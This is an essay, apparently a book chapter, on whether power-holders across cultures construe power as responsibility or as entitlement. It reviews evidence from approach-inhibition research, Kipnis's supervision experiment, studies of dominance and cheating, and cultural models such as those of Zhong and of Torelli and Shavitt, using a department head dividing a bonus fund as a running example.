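# Power as responsibility and power as entitlement across cultures

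## What it means to construe power as responsibility or as entitlement

Social power is control over outcomes that other people care about, such as pay, grades or medical care. Some people who hold power see it as a responsibility towards those who depend on them, some as an entitlement to pursue their own ends, and many as a mixture of the two. Social psychologists call these understandings construals of power. Since the mid-2000s, cross-cultural psychologists have reported that the responsibility construal is more prominent in East Asia and the entitlement construal in the West, and that this difference affects what power-holders do.

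A department head might have $60,000 in bonuses to divide among twelve people, including herself, with no formula to follow and nobody to check the result.

If she construes her power as entitlement, she starts with her own share. She thinks she deserves more than the people in the department because she runs it, and 25,000 seems about right to her. The rest goes mainly to colleagues who have been useful to her. If she construes her power as responsibility, she starts by considering the others: who carried the big project in the spring, whose pay has slipped behind, and who would never ask. She writes down her reasons even though nobody wants to see them. She may still pay herself, but only by the standard she applied to everyone else. The final figures therefore do not show how she construes her power. A head who keeps 5,000 may have weighed her own work fairly, or may have wanted 25,000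 and feared gossip.

### Power, status and entitlement

Most experimenters use the definition of power from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), who define it as a person's relative capacity to change the states of others by giving or withholding resources or by punishing. They distinguish it from the desire for power, from dominance, which is a way of acting, and from influence, which depends on how the other person responds. So the department head has power from the day she receives the fund, before she has paid anyone and whether or not she ever wanted power.

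Status is the respect and admiration that a person receives from others. A retired engineer whom the whole department still consults has status without any control over the department's funds, which may belong to a head whom nobody respects. Gobel and Miyamoto (2023), in *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank*, treat control over resources, social class and the respect of others as different bases of social rank, but review the evidence on all of them together. A finding about high rank therefore needs to be checked before it is treated as a finding about power.

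*Power shapes power construal* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2024) describes psychological entitlement as a sense that one is more important and deserves more than others. It can be a lasting trait or a state that a situation brings on. The relevant case for the department head is narrower: believing that she deserves more because she holds the post.

A person's construal of power is what they think power is for and what they think it requires of whoever holds it. It is separate from how much power they have or feel they have. Scholl, Ellemers and colleagues (2022) stress this distinction in *Construal of power as opportunity or responsibility*, because a leader who feels burdened by duty might simply feel less powerful. In their experiments, people led to think of power as responsibility reported feeling as powerful as the other participants.

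### Beliefs, norms and motives

The department head may have a belief about what the powerful do (most heads skim the fund), a norm about what they ought to do (none of them should), and a motive of her own (she wants money for a new kitchen). Each can be present without the others, but studies of construal often mix them.

Wang and colleagues asked 261 Americans to describe a time when they had power or a time when they had none. The participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "Powerful people are more likely to use the power to benefit others." Those who had recalled having power agreed more with the statements about helping (an average of 5.08) than with the self-serving ones (4.19). Those who had recalled being powerless rated the two about equally, at 4.46 and 4.52. Wang and colleagues conclude that power itself shapes how people construe it. But the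 statements are about what powerful people do, not what power is for. Participants who had just described having power were partly rating themselves, while those who had described being powerless were rating people who had power over them. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect a "prosocial gloss", since people like to think well of themselves.

Sharon Shavitt, a marketing professor who studies culture, also combines belief and norm. She told the University of Illinois News Bureau, for *Consumer sentiment shaped by differing cultural attitudes toward power*, that societies differ both in how people view the powerful and in "what powerful people are supposed to do". The research behind her remark, Torelli and Shavitt's *Culture and concepts of power* (2010), covers beliefs about the proper use of power, personal memories of power, and attitudes. This breadth is defensible, because a concept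 of power shared within a society should affect all of these. But the researchers then have to show that the results agree, which takes more than using one word for them.

The bonus fund shows why it is useful to distinguish them. When nobody checks what the head does, a norm that she merely attributes to her colleagues has little influence on her. A norm that she accepts herself may have more, and her own motives influence her fully.

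### Four pairs of terms

The oldest of the contrasts is about motives. In *Power Is the Great Motivator* (1976), the Harvard psychologist David McClelland and the consultant David Burnham studied managers in large American companies and argued that good managers have a strong need for power, meaning a desire to have an impact and to influence people. They measured this need by scoring the content of short stories the managers wrote. In stories that combined a great deal of power imagery with signs of self-control, the heroes tended to use power on behalf of someone else. McClelland and Burnham called this socialized power. Writers whose stories were full of power but showed no restraint had a need for personal power. In an earlier study, such people were more often rude, drank too much, tried to exploit others sexually and collected prestige symbols like fancy cars and big offices. The measure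 that separates the two groups is activity inhibition, which Schultheiss and Brunstein (2002) define as restraint in expressing emotional and motivational impulses.

The "socialized" manager whom McClelland and Burnham admired served the institution and was not necessarily kind. They criticized managers who, almost without thinking, give an employee time off to look after a sick spouse, because colleagues regard such exceptions as unfair. In the research, product development and operations divisions of one company, the need for power outweighed the wish to be liked in 73% of the better managers (those whose subordinates had higher morale) and in 22% of the poorer ones. A socialized department head would divide the fund by rule and might well turn down the hardship case. Having the right motives did not guarantee good conduct, however. A sales manager they call George Prentice had exactly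 the right profile, but his colleagues knew him as a man who would "walk over his grandmother" to get ahead.

McClelland and the psychologist David Winter both asked why people strive for power and separated personal goals from social ones. That question does not apply to a head who inherited the fund with a job she took for other reasons. Torelli and Shavitt kept the labels but applied them to ideas about what power is for. They call the idea that power is for advancing one's own status and prestige a personalized concept of power, and the idea that it is for helping others a socialized one.

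The distinction between power as entitlement and power as responsibility comes from a model of culture by Zhong, Magee and colleagues (2006), in *Power, Culture, and Action*. They hold that Westerners think of power in terms of influence and entitlement, and East Asians in terms of responsibility and the effects of their behaviour on others. The model concerns what people associate with power, not why they seek it. In a word-association test by the same group, as Scholl and colleagues describe it, the words representing entitlement included "deserve" and "earn". This makes "entitlement" ambiguous, since people can feel they deserve a position without feeling they deserve extra rewards for holding it. For example, a leader may be sure that she earned her post through twenty years of work and still see no reason why it should bring her a larger bonus.

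Kai Sassenberg, Annika Scholl and their colleagues distinguish between construing power as an opportunity, or freedom to "make things happen", and construing it as a responsibility, or obligation to "take care of things" that nobody else can. Their example is a bank manager who decides on investments. If she sees her power as an opportunity, she feels free to follow ideas and visions, which may be her own, the bank's or the clients'. If she sees it as a responsibility, she feels that the task has fallen to her and that she must do it properly.

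People who see power as an opportunity are entitled only if they also think they deserve more than others. A department head who sees the fund as an opportunity might take nothing for herself and use it to keep an analyst who is about to leave, or to reward a risky project she believes in. Scholl and colleagues state that construing power as responsibility or as opportunity is neither selfish nor generous by definition. A leader can construe power as responsibility and still pursue a goal centred on herself, such as protecting her own well-being so that she can go on leading. Scholl and colleagues also treat responsibility and opportunity as separate dimensions, so a person can be high on both. In their unpublished data from about 145 German undergraduates, those with stronger collectivist values saw more responsibility in a high-power role (a correlation of 0.28) and also more opportunity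 (0.24). Those with stronger individualist values saw more opportunity (0.31), but individualist values had no reliable link with responsibility.

A study in which Westerners tend to construe power as opportunity therefore does not show that they feel entitled. Scholl and colleagues call the association of power with entitlement only "potentially indicative" of an opportunity construal. Much of the research they review measured responsibility for other people, and they concede that it may have captured the goal of benefiting others as well as the construal of power as responsibility.

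The newest pair concerns where power comes from. *Entrusted power enhances psychological other-orientation and altruistic behavioural tendencies* (Gobel, Choi and Uchida, 2025) distinguishes power that a person regards as achieved by merit from power that she regards as entrusted to her by others. Either view of where power comes from can go with either view of what it is for. The head may think that she won her post in open competition and that its purpose is to serve the department, or that her colleagues chose her and that the fund is her reward for winning them over. Gobel and colleagues find more concern for others among people who see their power as entrusted, but this link is an empirical finding and not part of the definition.

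All four pairs reflect a simpler contrast between self-orientation, which means thinking and acting for one's own goals, and other-orientation, which means thinking and acting for other people and the group. Gobel and Miyamoto point out that the two coexist in many situations. If the head fights for a larger fund next year, for example, she acts for both her staff and herself. When she divides a fixed sum, however, the two are nearly opposite ends of one scale, because each dollar she keeps leaves one less for others.

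### Individualism, rank and power distance

Cross-cultural psychologists needed a way to describe societies before they could link them to construals of power. They usually start with the contrast between individualism and collectivism. *Converging Measurement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism* (Triandis & Gelfand, 1998) lists four attributes that distinguish the two. Individualists define the self by personal qualities, put their own goals before the group's, weigh relationships by what each side gets out of them, and act on their attitudes more than on social norms. Collectivists tend to do the opposite on all four.

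Triandis and Gelfand added a distinction between horizontal orientations, which stress equality, and vertical ones, which stress rank. Combining the two contrasts gives four types. The sample items below come from their questionnaire. The example countries and the views of power come from *Culture and Business*, a review by Masuda, Ito and colleagues (2020), which draws on Torelli and Shavitt for the views of power.

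| Type | What people emphasise | Sample item | Example countries | View of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal individualism | Being distinct and self-reliant, with little interest in rank | "I'd rather depend on myself than others" | Sweden, Norway, Australia | Little interest in either personalized or socialized power |
| Vertical individualism | Winning status in competition with others | "It is important that I do my job better than others" | United States, United Kingdom, France | Personalized |
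| Horizontal collectivism | Common goals among equals who do not submit easily to authority | "The well-being of my coworkers is important to me" | Brazil | Socialized, with hostility to authorities who abuse power |
| Vertical collectivism | Sacrifice for the group and deference to its authorities | "It is important to me that I respect the decisions made by my groups" | India, Japan, South Korea | Strong duty to the group among those with power, weaker among those without |

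None of these items mentions holding power. The vertical collectivism items concern family duty and respect for group decisions, so a high score is better evidence of how a person follows than of how she would lead. Oyserman (2008), in *High Power Low Power and Equality*, objected that the scheme does not distinguish people with power from people without it, although experiments had shown that the two groups think differently. The last row of the table supports this objection, since vertical collectivists apparently view power differently depending on whether they have any.

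The two collectivist types are also hard to tell apart. Triandis and Gelfand gave 127 Illinois undergraduates both the questionnaire and a set of everyday choices, such as whether to buy clothes that suit one's personality, impress others, match what friends wear or follow a parent's advice. Questionnaire scores for horizontal and vertical collectivism correlated at 0.50. The vertical collectivism score also correlated more strongly with horizontal collectivist choices (0.41) than with the vertical collectivist choices it should have matched (0.29). Torelli and Shavitt tie the socialized concept of power to horizontal collectivism in particular, so their claim depends on one of the scheme's weaker distinctions.

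Power distance measures how far people accept unequal power, though readers easily mistake it for a measure of what power is for. Geert Hofstede introduced it in 1980 from surveys of IBM employees around the world. Masuda and colleagues explain that employees tend to accept the existing hierarchy where power distance is large. Where it is small, they try to even out power and want reasons for any inequality that remains. Staff may accept that the department head decides alone because they trust her to look after them, or because they gave up long ago on getting a fair share, and their score would be the same in either case.

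Wang and colleagues suggest in passing that large power distance may foster a personalized construal of power and small power distance a socialized one. This fits East Asia poorly. The table lists Japan and South Korea as societies that accept rank, yet Zhong and colleagues expect people in that region to connect power with responsibility. Another difficulty is that Hofstede built his framework to compare countries, but in one survey of 180 studies that Masuda and colleagues cite, 48% applied it to individuals. Critics call this an ecological fallacy, because a national average is a poor guide to any one department head.

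### Three views of the same fund

Researchers who agree on most of these definitions still disagree about what will happen to the 60,000 dollars. Keltner and colleagues propose that power changes people in the same way everywhere, turning their attention to rewards and making action easier, so it should affect a head in Seoul as much as a head in Chicago. Torelli and Shavitt, like Zhong and colleagues, maintain that people learn from their culture what power is for, so the two heads begin with different ideas of what the fund is. A third view is that power frees people to act and culture supplies the goal, so Gobel and Miyamoto expect high-ranking people in both places to pursue their own ends, and those in East Asia to pursue the good of others as well. These researchers disagree about whether power itself pushes people toward particular aims or only strengthens the aims they already have,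 and about whether the reported differences between societies would still appear with better samples and measures. They also disagree about whether changing only how the head construes power, with the post and the culture unchanged, would alter how the head divides the money, and about whether people raised to speak of power as duty take any less when nobody is checking.

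## The view that power changes people in the same way everywhere

The argument that power changes people in the same way everywhere starts with evolution. Humans, like many other animals, inherited a desire for rank because rank gives its holder first claim on food, space and mates. Other people usually keep that desire in check. A colleague who grabs too much, for example, loses friends and stops receiving favours. Power weakens this restraint because the people who might object now depend on the person who holds it. People with unchecked power will therefore tend to serve themselves, whatever their society has taught them about duty.

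On this view, culture mostly affects how selfish behavior by people in power looks. The Chicago head might keep 25,000 dollars and call it a performance award, while the head in Seoul might move the same sum into a budget for looking after the team and spend it as she likes. The first would talk to an interviewer about merit and the second about duty, but their staff would lose the same amount.

### Approach and inhibition

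The psychological step in this argument comes from Keltner and colleagues (2003), who propose that power activates the approach system and that lack of power activates the inhibition system. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, explains the older distinction between these two systems, which regulate behaviour. The approach system responds to rewards and moves a person towards them. The inhibition system works as an alarm, interrupting what the person is doing and making her watchful and uneasy. Keltner and colleagues reason from people's circumstances. Powerful people have more rewards within reach and more freedom to pursue them, while people without power face more threats, punishment and social constraint.

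The powerful should then feel better, pay more attention to rewards, think more automatically and act with less restraint. The powerless should feel worse, watch for threats, think more deliberately and hold back. So when the fund arrives, the head is in a good mood and thinks of what the money could do before she thinks of who might complain. She goes by her first impression of each employee and signs the list that afternoon. An analyst on her staff rereads his email three times and decides not to ask about his bonus.

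Acting faster does not make the head selfish, since she might be rushing to reward someone else. Two further predictions do involve self-interest, that powerful people come to treat others as means to their own ends and that they more often behave in socially inappropriate ways. One can accept that power speeds people up and still doubt both predictions.

The theory is also less sweeping than the view it supports, that culture changes only how the effects of power are displayed. Keltner and colleagues expected the effects to vary with how secure the power is, whether the holder must answer for her decisions, and personality and culture.

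Galinsky et al. (2003), in *From power to action*, more boldly assume that most people experience power at some point and that the experience has "metamorphic effects" on them. In one of their experiments, described in *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015), an annoying fan was blowing in the room, and participants hadn't been told whether they could touch it. Those in the high-power condition were more likely to move it. The result fits the idea of disinhibited action very well, but moving a fan harms nobody, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would use power over the bonus fund.

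### Kipnis's supervisors

An older experiment, reported in *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), more closely resembled an office. The psychologist David Kipnis had 28 students supervise a simulated work task. According to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), Kipnis told half of them that they had several institutional powers for motivating their subordinates and gave the other half no such instructions. Almost all the supervisors who had these powers used them. They also thought less of their subordinates' work and believed that their own control, rather than any wish to do well, explained the subordinates' efforts.

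That last result suggests how power might produce entitlement without any cultural influence. A supervisor who can reward and punish sees people working and concludes that she made them work. She then sees their output as her achievement and thinks she deserves a larger share of the proceeds.

The experiment supports only part of this story. Each condition had about fourteen people. Students who are given a set of tools and told they are for motivating workers will probably use them, and using a power that comes with the job is not abusing it. The results concern how the supervisors managed and judged their workers, not whether they enriched themselves. In a small pilot replication that MacLellan ran four decades later, participants rarely used their powers in any condition, across 28 leadership attempts. The pilot is too small to overturn Kipnis's result, but the original experiment was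 not much larger.

### Alliances, prestige and the forager's dislike of bosses

The claim that people inherit motives for rank is probably the safest part of the argument. Dominance is the tendency to push for power and advantage through forceful and fearless behaviour. Kim and Guinote (2021) point out in *Cheating at the Top* that it appears in the preschool years, before children can reason much about morality, and that it is self-serving at that age, as it is in other species. But people seem to have inherited other motives concerning rank as well.

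*A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) discusses the history of primate hierarchies. Stags settle rank by locking horns, and the stronger animal wins. Among higher primates, two weaker animals can join forces against a stronger one, which cancels much of the advantage of size. An animal that wants to stay on top therefore has to earn the others' consent by settling quarrels, enforcing the group's norms and sharing resources fairly. Humans can also talk, so subordinates can ruin a bully's reputation. In this model, subordinates grant power to people who advance the group's interests and use gossip to restrain those who do not.

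The theory behind the model is better developed than the human evidence for it. Researchers followed a fraternity, a sorority and a mixed student residence as hierarchies formed, and extraverted members of the fraternity and the sorority gained more standing among their peers. Keltner and his co-authors interpret this as a reward for engaging with other people's interests. But extraversion includes assertiveness and high energy as well as sociability, and an assertive, lively person may gain standing without doing much for others.

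Anthropologists have complicated this view in two further ways. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance from prestige, the deference people freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. A prestigious hunter does not need to threaten anyone, and he keeps his standing only while others want to learn from him. Christopher Boehm argued that members of foraging bands act together to restrain anyone who tries to dominate them. But in a later review of 150 years of ethnography, which Guinote cites, he found that small hunting and gathering societies did have power structures for keeping the peace and performing religious rituals.

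An evolved psychology of rank therefore includes a wish to be respected and a readiness to gang up on bullies, as well as a wish to be on top. Defenders of the universal view can reasonably reply that gossip and alliances restrain a would-be dominator because they threaten him, and that modern organisations weaken both threats. The department head got her post from the managers above her, so the twelve people below her cannot take it away, and they may never learn how she divided the money. If only outside threats restrain powerful people, she has no evolved reason to hold back in private.

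Keltner and his co-authors suggest that people also limit their own potential abuses by keeping a modest view of how much power they have. If so, a head might go on behaving as though her staff could depose her, long after they have lost the means to do it.

### Guessing the hypothesis

Sturm and Antonakis doubt much of the experimental evidence, whatever its theoretical basis. They mainly criticize the recall task, the cheapest and one of the most common ways to study power. The experimenter asks some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others to write about a time when they lacked it or about something dull, such as what they did yesterday. Everyone then makes a decision that may be generous or selfish. Someone who has just spent several minutes describing herself as a boss can guess what the study is about and may act as she thinks bosses act, whereas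 someone who wrote about yesterday has no such cue. Any difference between the groups may therefore reflect what people believe about power rather than what power does to them.

Sturm and Antonakis's objection matters even more when comparing cultures than it did for their own purposes. If participants act out their society's idea of a powerful person, a study that seems to show a universal effect of power may have measured a cultural belief. Most of the early experiments used Western students, who would largely share the same idea.

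Guinote observes that different ways of manipulating power generally produce similar effects, which would be odd if participants in the recall task were only acting a part. Sturm and Antonakis had already argued that agreement between a recall task and a study of real power would not show that the recall effects are genuine.

They also complain that participants in these studies seldom have real power over anyone or stand to gain by misusing it. Antonakis and his colleagues, led by Samuel Bendahan, tried to address this with a version of the dictator game, in which one player, the leader, decides how much money he and the others receive. Leaders could choose an option that raised their own payoff but destroyed some of the group's wealth. Those with more power were more likely to break social norms in this way, especially if they already had high testosterone.

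Sturm and Antonakis criticise the evidence for this view, but the best-designed test they describe supports it. Another result they report also supports it. In an investment task by Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau, powerful people made fewer self-interested decisions when they had to account for how they reached them. If power corrupts by removing constraints, putting one back should reduce the effect, as it did here.

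### Who ends up with power

Sturm and Antonakis raise another objection, about evidence from real workplaces. People who are easily corrupted may seek power because of what it can get them, so a survey could find more dishonesty among managers even if being a manager had never changed anybody. They trace this worry to Plato, who wanted to keep people out of office if they would be tempted to use it for their own benefit.

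Kim and Guinote tested this explanation in five studies with 1,366 people in Europe. They measured dominance with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way", and prestige by how respected people felt. They then gave most participants a chance to cheat. The table shows the correlations of dishonesty with dominance and with power; a star marks statistically significant ones.

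| Participants | Measure of dishonesty | Source of power | Dominance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 students | Reported two private throws of a die, with more raffle tickets for higher numbers | Not measured | 0.26* | – |
| 179 working adults | Claimed 14 or more from virtual dice fixed at 12, to qualify for better-paid work | Position at work | 0.22* | 0.17* |
| 141 students | Agreed with excuses for wrongdoing after a temptation to cheat | Random assignment as manager or assistant | 0.22* | −0.15 |
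| 178 working adults | Claimed to have solved puzzles that had no solution | Random assignment to a recall task | 0.18* | 0.08 |
| 664 adults | Reported breaking Covid-19 rules | Supervisory post (500 people in work) | 0.14* | 0.09* |

Kim and Guinote found that dominance predicted dishonesty in every study, though never strongly, and that prestige had no reliable correlation with it. The link between power and dishonesty was inconsistent. In the two studies of real jobs, people with power were more dishonest and also more dominant. Once Kim and Guinote controlled for dominance, the link between power and dishonesty was no longer significant. They conclude that when power seems to corrupt, it is because dominant people are overrepresented in powerful positions.

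The figures do not quite support that conclusion, because self-selection explains some of the link between power and dishonesty in these samples, but not most of it. When dominance and prestige were added to the analysis, the coefficient for power fell from 0.360 to 0.299 in the study with the fixed dice and from 0.121 to 0.103 in the Covid-19 study. About five-sixths of the association remained in both cases, although it went from just above the usual threshold for significance to just below it.

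The two randomised studies are stronger evidence against the universal view, because chance decided who had power, which rules out self-selection. In one, recalling having power did not increase cheating. In the other, Kim and Guinote made some students managers of an imaginary art gallery, with control over an assistant's reward. These students were slightly less ready to excuse wrongdoing once dominance and other differences were taken into account. Kim and Guinote suspect that the high-status role made the students feel responsible, but they did not test this.

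These results weaken the premise that power by itself releases self-serving conduct. They don't weaken the premise about inherited motives and may even support it, since the people who most wanted to be on top were the ones who cheated. There is also weak evidence that power gives dominant people more freedom to break rules. In the Covid-19 study, dominance predicted rule-breaking among those who supervised others but not among those who did not, although the difference between the two groups narrowly missed significance.

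Participants who cheated in Kim and Guinote's studies were mostly cheating an experimenter, and the puzzles paid at most 50 pence. None cheated a subordinate who was afraid to complain. The universal view depends on that situation, in which the people who would normally object cannot risk doing so, and the studies hardly examine it.

### The evidence in bulk

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) have since combined 1,712 effects from 813 samples and nearly 270,000 participants in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*. They judge the theory well supported. Power increases approach more than it reduces inhibition, and it affects behaviour mainly through feelings and less through thought and attention.

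That strongly supports the claim that power energises people, but gives weaker support to the claim that it makes them selfish. The W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an account of the same review from Sabey's own university, reports that power goes with more helping as well as with more aggression and sexual harassment. "Power is like caffeine," Sabey told the school, because it strengthens whatever a person would normally do. Pooling studies also does not remove the problem of participants who guess the hypothesis. If recall tasks push results in one direction, combining hundreds of them makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

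Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, ran a smaller analysis that separates good conduct from bad. After correction for measurement error, power correlated at 0.19 with competitive, dishonest, aggressive and self-serving behaviour, and at 0.21 with acceptable kinds of initiative, such as speaking up and innovating. Its correlation with altruism and helping was −0.07, which was not significant and is hard to reconcile with Sabey's report that powerful people help more.

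The effects vary widely around these averages. For self-serving behaviours, Wei and Jiao estimate that the true correlation with power lies between −0.17 and 0.51 in the middle 80% of settings. This means that in some settings people with more power behave better than people with less. Part of the range must come from grouping behaviours as different as lying and corporate overinvestment, but the range is still hard to reconcile with an effect that is the same everywhere.

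Most of the pooled studies also measured or induced a feeling of power. Felt power correlated at 0.23 with approach behaviour of all kinds, and actual position at only 0.09. Confident people may well report both more influence and more initiative, which would inflate the 0.23. The universal view is about people who actually control a fund, so 0.09 is the relevant figure.

Wei and Jiao could also compare countries, which few earlier researchers had been able to do. Their preprint, *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2024), lists samples from 18 countries, and 63 of its 154 papers were in Chinese. The link between felt power and approach behaviour was stronger in countries with greater power distance, by about 0.004 for each point on Hofstede's index. The United States scores 40 and China 80, so the estimate implies a difference of roughly 0.16 between them, which is large beside an average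 of 0.23. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled experiments on helping and similar conduct and found no significant difference by cultural background. That result does not establish that the effects are equal, and it concerns only one kind of behaviour.

The finding on power distance is a problem for the claim that culture alters only the display, but less of a problem for the rest of the universal argument. Wei and Jiao attribute the finding to weaker constraint, since people with power meet less resistance and act more freely where others rarely challenge authority. On that reading, culture sets how much restraint power removes, and human nature determines how people then act. But the behaviour they pooled includes innovation and knowledge sharing as well as cheating. A head who meets little resistance will act more boldly whether she thinks the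 fund is for her or for her staff, and Wei and Jiao did not measure which she thinks.

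## The view that people learn from their culture what power is for

Researchers who hold the second view start with what the head thinks the fund is for. They believe she learned this long before her promotion, from her parents, teachers and managers, and that heads in Seoul and Chicago will usually have learned different things.

The political scientist Lucian Pye stated this view more boldly than the psychologists who came after him. In *Asian Power and Politics* (1985), he argued that power differs profoundly from culture to culture, and that general theories of it "miss the point entirely". He thought that exercising power in Asia largely meant performing a high-status role. If he is right, it makes little sense to average the effects of power over hundreds of samples, as Sabey and colleagues did, because power was not the same thing in all of them.

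Pye's position is hard to accept in full, because anyone who reports that two societies understand power differently must already have recognised power in both. Control over someone's pay looks much the same in Seoul and Chicago, even if people in the two cities disagree about what it is for. Psychologists therefore kept one definition of power and looked for cultural differences in how people understand it. But they adopted another of Pye's assumptions, that a society has a reasonably coherent view of matters such as authority.

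### From the self to restraint

In *Power, Culture, and Action*, Zhong, Magee and colleagues start their explanation of the difference between East Asia and the West with how people see themselves, using a distinction from *Culture and the Self* (1991) by the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama. Someone with an independent view of the self thinks of herself as a separate person with her own qualities, while someone with an interdependent view thinks of herself as part of her relationships. If asked who she is, a woman with an independent view might say that she is ambitious and good with numbers, while a woman with an interdependent view might say that she runs the analysis department and is the eldest of three sisters.

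Zhong and colleagues expect people's idea of power to depend on their view of the self. Westerners, who tend towards independence, would associate power mainly with influence and entitlement, while East Asians, who tend towards interdependence, would associate it mainly with responsibility. Park and colleagues (2013), who extended the model to body posture, explain the reasoning for the West. People there learn to express their feelings, think well of themselves and stand out from others, so they come to see power as a chance to do these things more. For East Asia, Park and colleagues point to Confucianism and Buddhism, which both treat the self as closely connected to other people.

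According to the last part of the model, which concerns behaviour, a Westerner who gains power acts assertively to satisfy herself, while an East Asian who gains power thinks about how her actions will affect other people and holds back.

Two of the researchers who made this prediction, Joe Magee and Adam Galinsky, were limiting a finding they had published three years earlier, in the paper that included the experiment with the annoying fan. Galinsky et al. also reported there that people with power over a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack. In a social dilemma, where what is best for each person is bad for the group, people who had been led to feel powerful were more likely to act, whether acting helped or harmed the others. According to the later model, results like these hold for people with an independent view of the self, but in East Asia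 power should make people less likely to act.

The model can fail at any of its steps, and geography raises a problem for the step from an interdependent view of the self to a view of power as responsibility. Markus and Kitayama attribute the interdependent view to African, Latin American and many southern European cultures as well as Asian ones. If that view is enough to make people see power as responsibility, department heads in Lagos, Lima and Naples should see it that way too. If it also takes something more specific to East Asia, the model does not identify it.

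The step from responsibility to restraint is also doubtful, because duty often requires action. Suppose an analyst's pay has fallen behind over several years and only the head can correct it. A head who feels responsible for him will act at once, because holding back would let him down. Zhong and colleagues allow for such cases by adding that the effect depends on the type of action and on which groups it affects. This is sensible, but it makes the model harder to refute. If a critic points to a forceful manager in Seoul, a defender can reply that the effect doesn't apply to her type of action.

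Restraint can have other motives. The chapter opens with advice from the *Tao Te Ching* to conquer with inaction, which recommends holding back as a way to win. A head who delays her decision on the fund would be showing restraint whether she was thinking about her staff or waiting for a rival to make a mistake.

### "Power" for 86 milliseconds

The best-known evidence for the middle step is a word-recognition experiment from Zhong's group, which Gobel and Miyamoto describe in their review. Participants saw strings of letters and decided as quickly as they could whether each was a word. Some of the words concerned entitlement, such as "merit" and "deserve", and others concerned responsibility, such as "dependable" and "duty". Just before each string, either "power" or the control word "paper" appeared on the screen for 86 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to notice.

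The method relies on the fact that seeing one word makes related words easier to recognise. People recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "table" because nurses and doctors are connected in memory. If someone connects power with entitlement, a glimpse of the word "power" should help her recognise "deserve".

Some words are easier to recognise than others whatever comes before them, which is why the experiment needs "paper". The quantity of interest is how much more "power" speeds up one set of words than the other:

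lean towards entitlement = (E after "paper" − E after "power") − (R after "paper" − R after "power")

Here E is the average time taken to recognise an entitlement word and R the average time for a responsibility word. Suppose an American recognises "deserve" in 600 milliseconds after "paper" and 570 after "power", and "duty" in 610 milliseconds after "paper" and 605 after "power". "Power" speeds up her recognition of "deserve" by 30 milliseconds and of "duty" by 5, a difference of 25 milliseconds in favour of entitlement. If the theory is right, this difference should be positive for Americans and negative for East Asians.

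Gobel and Miyamoto report that after a flash of the word "power", the Americans recognised entitlement words faster than responsibility words, and the East Asians did the reverse. They do not give the number of participants or the size of the differences, so their account supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not about how far apart the two groups are. They also give no results for the control word, "paper", so the East Asian participants may simply have been quicker with words like "duty" after any word, which the control was meant to rule out.

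The experiment avoids Sturm and Antonakis's objection to recall tasks. Participants who do not know they have seen the word "power" can hardly guess what the experimenter wants, and they cannot present themselves as kinder than they are.

It is less certain how to interpret these words, because "merit" and "deserve" fit both the belief that powerful people earned their posts and the belief that they should get extra rewards.

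People can also associate power with duty without believing that power carries duties. If a country's politicians constantly talk of duty, people there will make the association even if they think the politicians are lying. The experiment can show which ideas people associate, but not whether they accept those ideas and act on them, as a theory about conduct requires.

### Personalized and socialized power in five studies

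In *Culture and concepts of power*, Carlos Torelli and Sharon Shavitt examined how the four cultural orientations relate to ideas of power, rather than comparing East Asia with the West. Their participants included European Americans, East Asians, Hispanic immigrants to the United States, and students in Brazil and Norway. Across five studies, they found that vertical individualism was associated with the personalized concept, that power is for one's own standing, and horizontal collectivism with the socialized concept, that power is for helping others.

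Some of the evidence concerned beliefs about how people should use power. This is the most direct measure but also the easiest to distort, since few people will tell a researcher that managers should use power for their own benefit. Torelli and Shavitt therefore also examined people's memories of power. To recall an occasion that involved power, a person has to decide what counts as one, and her choice shows what she takes power to be without her having to defend that view. One person might remember winning a budget fight, while another might remember helping a nervous trainee through his first month. But memories also depend on opportunity. Someone whose only experience of power was looking after younger brothers will remember helping them, whatever she thinks power is for.

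Torelli and Shavitt also studied brands. They reasoned that people like things that serve their goals, so someone who sees power as a route to prestige should like brands that stand for prestige. Shavitt told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people with a vertical individualist orientation did prefer such brands, while those with a horizontal collectivist orientation preferred brands associated with concern for the welfare of others. The Brazilians had the highest horizontal collectivist scores of any group and liked the socially minded brands better. The Norwegians had some of the lowest vertical individualist scores and liked the prestige brands least.

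The brand results fit the theory but are its weakest support, because shoppers do not control anyone's pay. The link may also be partly built into the measures. People who agree that it is important to do their job better than others are likely to enjoy owning things that advertise success, even if they have no view about what a department head should do with a bonus fund.

Torelli and Shavitt also found that cultural orientation predicted the contexts and ways in which people use and defend power. They found this pattern among individuals as well as between cultural groups, so the finding does not rest on national averages alone.

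One of Shavitt's own examples shows the risk of applying such findings to whole regions. In 2010 she used Donald Trump, then a property developer and television personality, as a symbol of power that is openly "out for himself", and supposed that he was popular in Manhattan but would be much less popular in North Dakota. In each of the three presidential elections he later ran in, Trump won North Dakota by more than thirty points and lost Manhattan heavily. These results suggest that a region's reputation is a poor guide to its idea of power, though they don't refute the theory, because people vote for many reasons.

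Her example from Latin America raises a different difficulty, which is that leaders can profess collectivism without acting on it. She told the News Bureau that leaders such as Hugo Chávez, then president of Venezuela, "drape themselves in collectivism", and that people often idealise them as protectors of the helpless. Where people expect the powerful to be benefactors, an ambitious politician has good reason to look like one, and a defender of the universal view would say that culture changes only how the powerful present themselves. Evidence about people's beliefs, memories and tastes in brands cannot settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what politicians do with the money they control.

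### Where Japan fits

Psychologists often cite Torelli and Shavitt alongside Zhong and colleagues as though they had found the same thing. Gobel and Miyamoto, for example, introduce the second finding with "similarly" and put "vertical" and "horizontal" in parentheses. The distinction is important because Torelli and Shavitt connect socialized power with horizontal collectivism, whose standard example is Brazil. They class Japan as vertical collectivist and make no specific prediction for that type.

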